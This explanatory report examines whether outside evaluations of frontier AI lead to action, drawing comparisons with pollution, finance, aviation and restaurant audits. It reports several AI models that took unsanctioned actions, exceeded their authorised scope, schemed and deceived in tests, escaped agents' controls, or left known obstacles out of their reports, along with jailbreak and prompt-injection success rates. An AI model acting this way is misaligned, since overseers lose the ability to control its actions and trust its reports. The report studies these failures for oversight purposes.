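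Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, an outside evaluator who did 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing one. But AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. The two counts use different definitions, models and tasks, so neither shows how often models misbehave in general. They do suggest that evaluators can learn more from a well-chosen scenario than from thousands of extra runs.

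No one has counted the failures that checks prevented. When CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, an attacker could have exploited them, but there was no incident to record. A list of incidents includes only the cases where prevention failed, so it can't show what share of dangerous behavior the checks catch. Companies could provide part of that count by publishing how many internal alerts and outside findings led them to stop a test, change a model or delay a release.

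## Whether companies and governments act on outside findings

An outside evaluator's finding makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center searched the public record for company responses to 179 serious findings and found specific, credited responses to only 25. Outside findings have changed some models before release, including one in November 2026, but only because the company agreed to the change. Governments have mostly responded with advice and investigations.

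### How the Belfer Center counted responses

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in the reports, then narrowed the list.

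| What they counted | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| Significant risks with no documented company response | 154 of 179 (86.0%) | The company had not published a specific and proportionate mitigation and explicitly attributed it |
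| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 (19.0%) | Documented policy uptake, with binding action in one case |

A mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A company can't easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant to its policy, because the researchers judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks.

The percentages depend on which findings are in the denominator. Dividing the 25 company responses by all 1,120 findings would give about 2%, but most of those findings didn't report a hazard in a particular model, so the companies may have had nothing to fix. The company and policy figures are also based on different groups of findings and different standards, so they don't show that governments respond more often than companies.

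### What a missing response can mean

Companies may have ignored fewer than the 86% of serious findings that received no qualifying public response. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found it. It might also have good reasons to reject a finding. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some outside recommendations on its gpt-oss model, but a reasoned refusal isn't a mitigation, so it wouldn't meet the study's definition. Findings from summer 2026 also had only a few months to get a response before the study came out.

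Companies have dealt with most of the 179 findings only if they fixed at least 65 of the 154 that have no qualifying record. Outsiders can't rule that out, but when a company fixes a flaw privately, its customers can't tell whether they are still exposed.

The count could also make companies look better than they are in other ways. The definition requires a documented mitigation but not proof that it worked. The count also covers only published reports, and evaluators often need a company's approval to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a case in which Google DeepMind received outside testers' analyses and raw data, had its own experts rate the severity of the harms, and wrote the reports internally. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers. The 449 reports would not include serious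 findings from such tests if no one published them.

Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he had argued for stronger outside checks before he counted responses to the existing ones. He and his colleagues conclude that the industry needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. The count supports that recommendation even if many private fixes exist, because a formal procedure would reveal them.

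The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a more modest purpose for outside assessments, which is to complement a company's own. An assessment can do that without changing a model, so a low rate of changes across all outside assessments wouldn't mean they had failed. That argument is much weaker for the 179 findings in the study, since each pointed to a significant risk.

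### Findings that changed a model

The best-documented recent case involves SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| October 30 | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
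| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes a summary and its full technical report |

With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests for help getting genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' checks. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests in the same setup. The new model sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and still helped evade the checks, but a user could have applied the same method to a dangerous sequence.

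After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if an attacker got around the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted user.

SecureBio ran the same test before and after the change, which is strong evidence that an outside finding led to it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR about this cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. But a perfect score on one test doesn't show that the model would refuse other dangerous requests. The public also didn't learn of the problem until two weeks after the release.

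The case also shows how the Belfer Center's rule could miss a real fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports a change to the model's refusals, which may be the same fix, but the passage Zvi quotes doesn't mention SecureBio. Unless OpenAI credited SecureBio elsewhere, a researcher applying the rule would record no response.

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, publicly or internally, because the model schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the model's system card and released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* says its author had never seen a release blocked over such findings, and this case comes close. But Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests, so it might have made the same decision without Apollo.

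Other outside work has led companies to change their evidence instead of their models. For example, OpenAI revised its gpt-oss experiment, and Anthropic corrected its risk reports. Such changes better inform decision-makers, but they make a model safer only if the company then decides differently.

### How four companies answered a government test

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It used a mass-casualty bombing scenario for two of the chatbots and a power grid attack scenario for the other two. All four refused some requests or applied other safeguards, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators combined these answers with outside sources and their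 own experience to produce plans that the GAO considered largely viable.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* includes the companies' written replies. Anthropic asked whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. OpenAI objected that the GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators added. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards, and Anthropic also described new protections.

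Some of these objections are fair. The GAO agreed that a comparison with ordinary searches would be useful, though it hadn't set out to make one. It also accepted Anthropic's point that the investigators had run too few trials for statistical significance. But neither point explains why the safeguards failed within 12 hours. The investigators also saw little sign that the companies recognized the danger. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was for safety or by mistake.

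OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often and gave safer answers. This is more useful than a general promise to improve, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the GAO's report doesn't verify the results. The improvement may also be unrelated to the GAO's work, since companies regularly update their safeguards. Other researchers can't repeat the GAO's tests exactly because it withheld its prompts and methods to avoid helping attackers. The GAO could verify the improvement by rerunning its tests on the current models.

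### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has also held back a model because of its own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

AISI's test of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, gave outsiders some reason to expect this problem, and OpenAI covered the test in that model's system card. But a test of one model doesn't show how its successor will behave, and AISI didn't publish its most striking figure until the day the shelving became public.

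OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had seen it exceed its scope, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra when its own staff saw a similar fault. These decisions don't establish that OpenAI acts on its own findings but not on those of outsiders. AISI had switched off the cyber filters for its test, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities. Without the internal results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the fault had become worse or the company had become more cautious.

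OpenAI's confidentiality terms would have made it hard for an evaluator who had tested GPT-6.1 Astra to warn the public. The evaluator also couldn't have forced OpenAI to hold the model back, since neither those terms nor California's SB 53 gives evaluators a say in release decisions. Outsiders could advise against a release, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4, but the company would decide whether to follow that advice.

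*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that during the most dangerous period of AI development, outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts needed to analyze the risk, and the company should report the rest. On that view, an outside assessor trying to identify another model like GPT-6.1 Astra needs to see the company's internal test results more than to run another test. OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators seven weeks after news of Astra's shelving, but each has a limited task.

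OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. In the safety highlights that Zvi quotes, OpenAI compares it with GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra on staying within scope would have been better evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the fault that led it to shelve that model.

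### What governments have done with the findings

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest example of a regulator using a company's disclosure. It cites OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents, which the state might never have learned otherwise.

The role of disclosures in federal inquiries is less clear. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted the investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September, after OpenAI and METR had published their reports, so he could have used both, but the timing doesn't show whether he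 did.

The GAO's findings have a more direct route to lawmakers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress. MeriTalk reports that she plans to devote one of the committee's first hearings to AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. A hearing could lead to legislation, but it doesn't require companies to fix anything.

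Most of the policy uptake in the Belfer Center's count was also non-binding. A later example, from after the period the study covers, is the British response to AISI's Zero Energy results. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to take outdated systems offline and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. Its deputy chief technology officer said the advice wasn't new but had become more urgent. Organizations that follow it will be harder to attack, but the advice leaves the burden of dealing with a more dangerous model to its potential victims.

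Governments may also find it harder to act on unwelcome findings if their own evaluators lose independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could bring urgent findings to powerful people sooner, but it could also let them discourage work that might embarrass the administration or a favored company.

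### Journalists, researchers, buyers and insurers

Journalists and researchers are the most visible users of these disclosures. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July report by the radio program Here & Now, covered an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included six questions on outside testing before release and 16 on whistleblowing. Companies therefore face public criticism based partly on what they disclose.

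Specialists also read the cards for technical detail. Four days after OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card, Turner highlighted several biology tests he hadn't seen before in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In one, OpenAI used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to check whether a model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. Other researchers can learn from such a test design even without access to the data.

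Campaigners also make some use of outside evaluations. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* says that ControlAI sometimes mentions evaluators' studies but has relied much more on leading experts' public statement about extinction. The essay describes technical results as less useful without context.

There is much less evidence that buyers act on outside findings. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* told banks to assume that attackers now have the same AI tools as their defenders. A bank could act on that warning by strengthening its own security without changing which model it buys.

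Gray Swan has built a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, partly for companies that want to deploy a model. Some of the differences between models are large enough to affect which one a company chooses. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests allowing up to 15 prompt injection attempts, attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3%. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that such comparisons will push developers to compete on safety. For that to happen, customers would have to reject models that score badly, and developers would have to realize why they lost the sale.

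Insurers have a financial reason to study system cards and outside tests, since they could have to pay for an AI system's failures. So far there is little public evidence that they set premiums or refuse coverage based on either.

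## Evidence from audits and disclosure in other industries

AI audits are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make companies safer over several years, but researchers have studied older kinds of audit and disclosure for much longer. In the best experiment, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in India. The auditors then reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Cases from finance and aviation suggest how checks fail when a company has power over the people checking it. Publishing results can also change behavior, but the best-known evidence that it protects people's health has not held up.

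These fields differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

| Field | Standard | Measurable outcome | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution in Gujarat | Legal limit for each pollutant | Pollution leaving the factory | Dozens of private firms | Three visits a year |
| Company accounts | Detailed accounting rules | Fraud or collapse, sometimes years later | Firms of many sizes | Every year |
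| Aircraft | Government certification rules | Crashes | A government agency, which delegates work to manufacturers | Before approval, with incident reports afterwards |
| Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles | Points lost for listed violations | Food poisoning | County inspectors | About twice a year |
| Frontier AI | Mostly each company's own thresholds | Some incidents, but no catastrophes to count | A few specialist groups and government institutes | Around some releases |

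### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to commission an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

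The regulator certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

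Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random, for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

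Near the end, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that this might happen.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

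Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer readings within the legal limit under the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't be the only explanation for the improvement.

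About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group accounted for part of the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The researchers believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had records of violations.

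The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power more than 70% of the time when the factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behavior mainly where the regulator was ready to punish violations.

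### Could Gujarat's reforms work for AI?

Some of the new AI laws resemble Gujarat's old system. California will vet and register auditors, and Illinois will require developers to hire auditors. Gujarat certified its auditors, made audits compulsory and set harsh penalties, but auditors still filed false reports. The 29% figure isn't an estimate for AI, though, because many of Gujarat's auditors competed to sell cheap paperwork, whereas METR, for example, refuses developers' money.

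Back-checks would be fairly easy to copy in AI audits. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. However, a 20% sample is a weaker deterrent when there are few audits. If an auditor files false reports on 15 factories and each report has a 20% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For an evaluator who files four false AI audit reports in a year, it is only 59%. An overseer of AI audits should therefore check a much larger share, and could perhaps check all of them.

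Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be harder. Two laboratories that sample the same wastewater should get similar results, but two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores because they use different harnesses. A bonus for matching a second team's scores could encourage evaluators to use the same methods and make the same mistakes.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer could give an auditor a model with a planted flaw, as researchers do in auditing games. This would at least catch an auditor who did no real work.

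Random assignment is also less useful with only a handful of specialized evaluators, because a biology group can't replace a team that studies deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. AI is clearly such a field, so an overseer could assign a team to a developer for several years. The team could then learn the developer's systems without depending on the developer for its next contract.

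The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but that evidence didn't come from random assignment. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer.

### When clients pay auditors and raters

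Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after concealing its financial problems. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped design, and it roughly doubled the income Andersen could lose if it upset Enron.

In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies continued to pay their own auditors.

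PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for careless work and for following checklists in ways that could miss larger problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as an example of how dependence on a large client can distort an auditor's incentives. Scandals like this show that professional audits can fail badly, but they don't show how often, because failed audits are more likely to be investigated than successful ones.

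Research on credit ratings offers better comparisons. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of whether this affects the ratings:

- Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of securities made from pools of debt. An internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team with closer ties to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.
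- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Researchers could try something similar in AI by having two evaluators, only one of them paid by the developer, run the same tests on the same model. They would find it harder to tell which evaluator was right. A default can expose a credit rating that was too high, but a claim that a model can't help build a novel weapon may never be tested in this way.

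Rules against mixing auditing with other business would carry over to AI more easily than limits on an auditor's dependence on one client. Apollo Research's plan to sell monitoring products, for example, creates a conflict much like Andersen's. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay within the 15% limit, and ten to stay within 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients outside frontier AI.

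Even a properly independent audit provides less assurance than people often assume. Financial auditors offer "reasonable assurance" about a company's accounts, but much of the public thinks an audit rules out fraud. The assurance levels proposed for AI audits are meant to prevent this misunderstanding, but they will help only if companies quote the level along with the favorable conclusion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

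The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. The FAA expanded this practice until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The employees doing this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing was still their employer. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to protect the schedule. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

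Commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record despite using delegation, so delegation alone is a poor explanation for the crashes. Delegation is more dangerous when employees are afraid to object and the regulator lacks the expertise to question their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that overseers in that position can end up approving a company's decisions without scrutiny.

Boeing at least had to certify its aircraft against government rules, while AI developers mostly set their own. AI overseers also lack aviation's long record of flights and crash investigations, which helps regulators tell whether a rule works.

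The staff surveys would be easy to copy, though. An embedded evaluator could anonymously ask a developer's safety staff whether managers had pressed them to change a conclusion and whether they felt safe objecting. A low score would be a good reason to examine the company's evidence more closely, but it wouldn't prove that a model was dangerous.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, and within a year most of its cities required restaurants to display the grade in the window. The county had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could therefore study what happened when customers could easily see those results.

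Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the letter grades for hygiene that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurants in 1998, using data on 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grades, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its sales. Where restaurants had to display their grades, sales rose 5.7% at those with an A and fell about 1% at those with a C. Average hygiene scores rose 5.3% where display was mandatory and 3.9% where it was voluntary, although restaurants in the voluntary areas may have expected display to become mandatory.

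Higher restaurant hygiene scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and estimated that the grades had reduced them by 20%.

Later research did not support that estimate. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) improved the methods and added data on illnesses that doctors must report. The working-paper version, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, describes hospital data from 1983 to 2009, more than five times as much as the original study used. Ho and colleagues partly attribute the original result to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history. If an outbreak makes illness unusually common before a policy starts, illness will probably fall afterwards even if the policy does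 nothing.

This matters beyond restaurants. Ho and colleagues recount that a 2014 review found little data to support disclosure policies in general but cited the Los Angeles study as a model of success.

The reanalysis concerns illness, so the grades may still have affected sales and scores. But without the health result, it isn't clear that the higher scores meant safer food. Leslie also warned against applying the findings everywhere, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal. A transparency index gives AI companies the same incentive.

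### When published information changes behavior

The way a result is presented can change how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The study gives no evidence about illness, but it suggests that a simple warning shown when people are choosing a restaurant can influence both customers and businesses.

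Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random and checked every restaurant against the same list of violations, and each restaurant posted its letter grade in the window. A system card is very different, because it can run to hundreds of pages and the company decides what to test and when. AI companies could publish short, standard summaries, but people would first have to agree on what a good score means.

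Diners also have a reason to care about hygiene, because they are the ones who get sick. A business that buys an AI model may likewise care whether attackers can hijack it, but has much less reason to choose based on whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. When risks fall mostly on outsiders, disclosure probably has to reach someone who can impose consequences, as Gujarat's regulator could.

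### Who should pay AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* draws on these industries to argue that AI needs alternatives to letting developers pay their auditors. It lists several options, which could be combined, and singles out payment by insurers or regulators for particular attention. It recommends none of them because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

| Who would pay | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
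|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | The policy limit caps their losses, so they have less reason to study harms far above it |
| A fund run by a regulator | A developer can't reward a lenient auditor with higher fees | Political leaders could put pressure on the regulator |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work | They need to know about failures that would affect them | They may neglect harm to outsiders, and each can wait for others to pay |
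| All developers, through an industry levy | No single developer controls an auditor's income | The industry may influence whoever spends the money |

Paying auditors from a regulator's fund is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but changing who pays may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform supported one another. If factories had still chosen their own auditors, auditors would have gained business from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

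An AI fund would have the same weakness if each developer could still choose its auditor. It also wouldn't stop developers from using access to unreleased models as leverage. A stronger system would have someone else select the auditor, would guarantee the auditor's access by law, and would check the auditor's work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. California's SB 813 still lets developers pay their auditors and bans only fees that depend on the audit's result, so an auditor can still hope that a favorable report will win the next contract.
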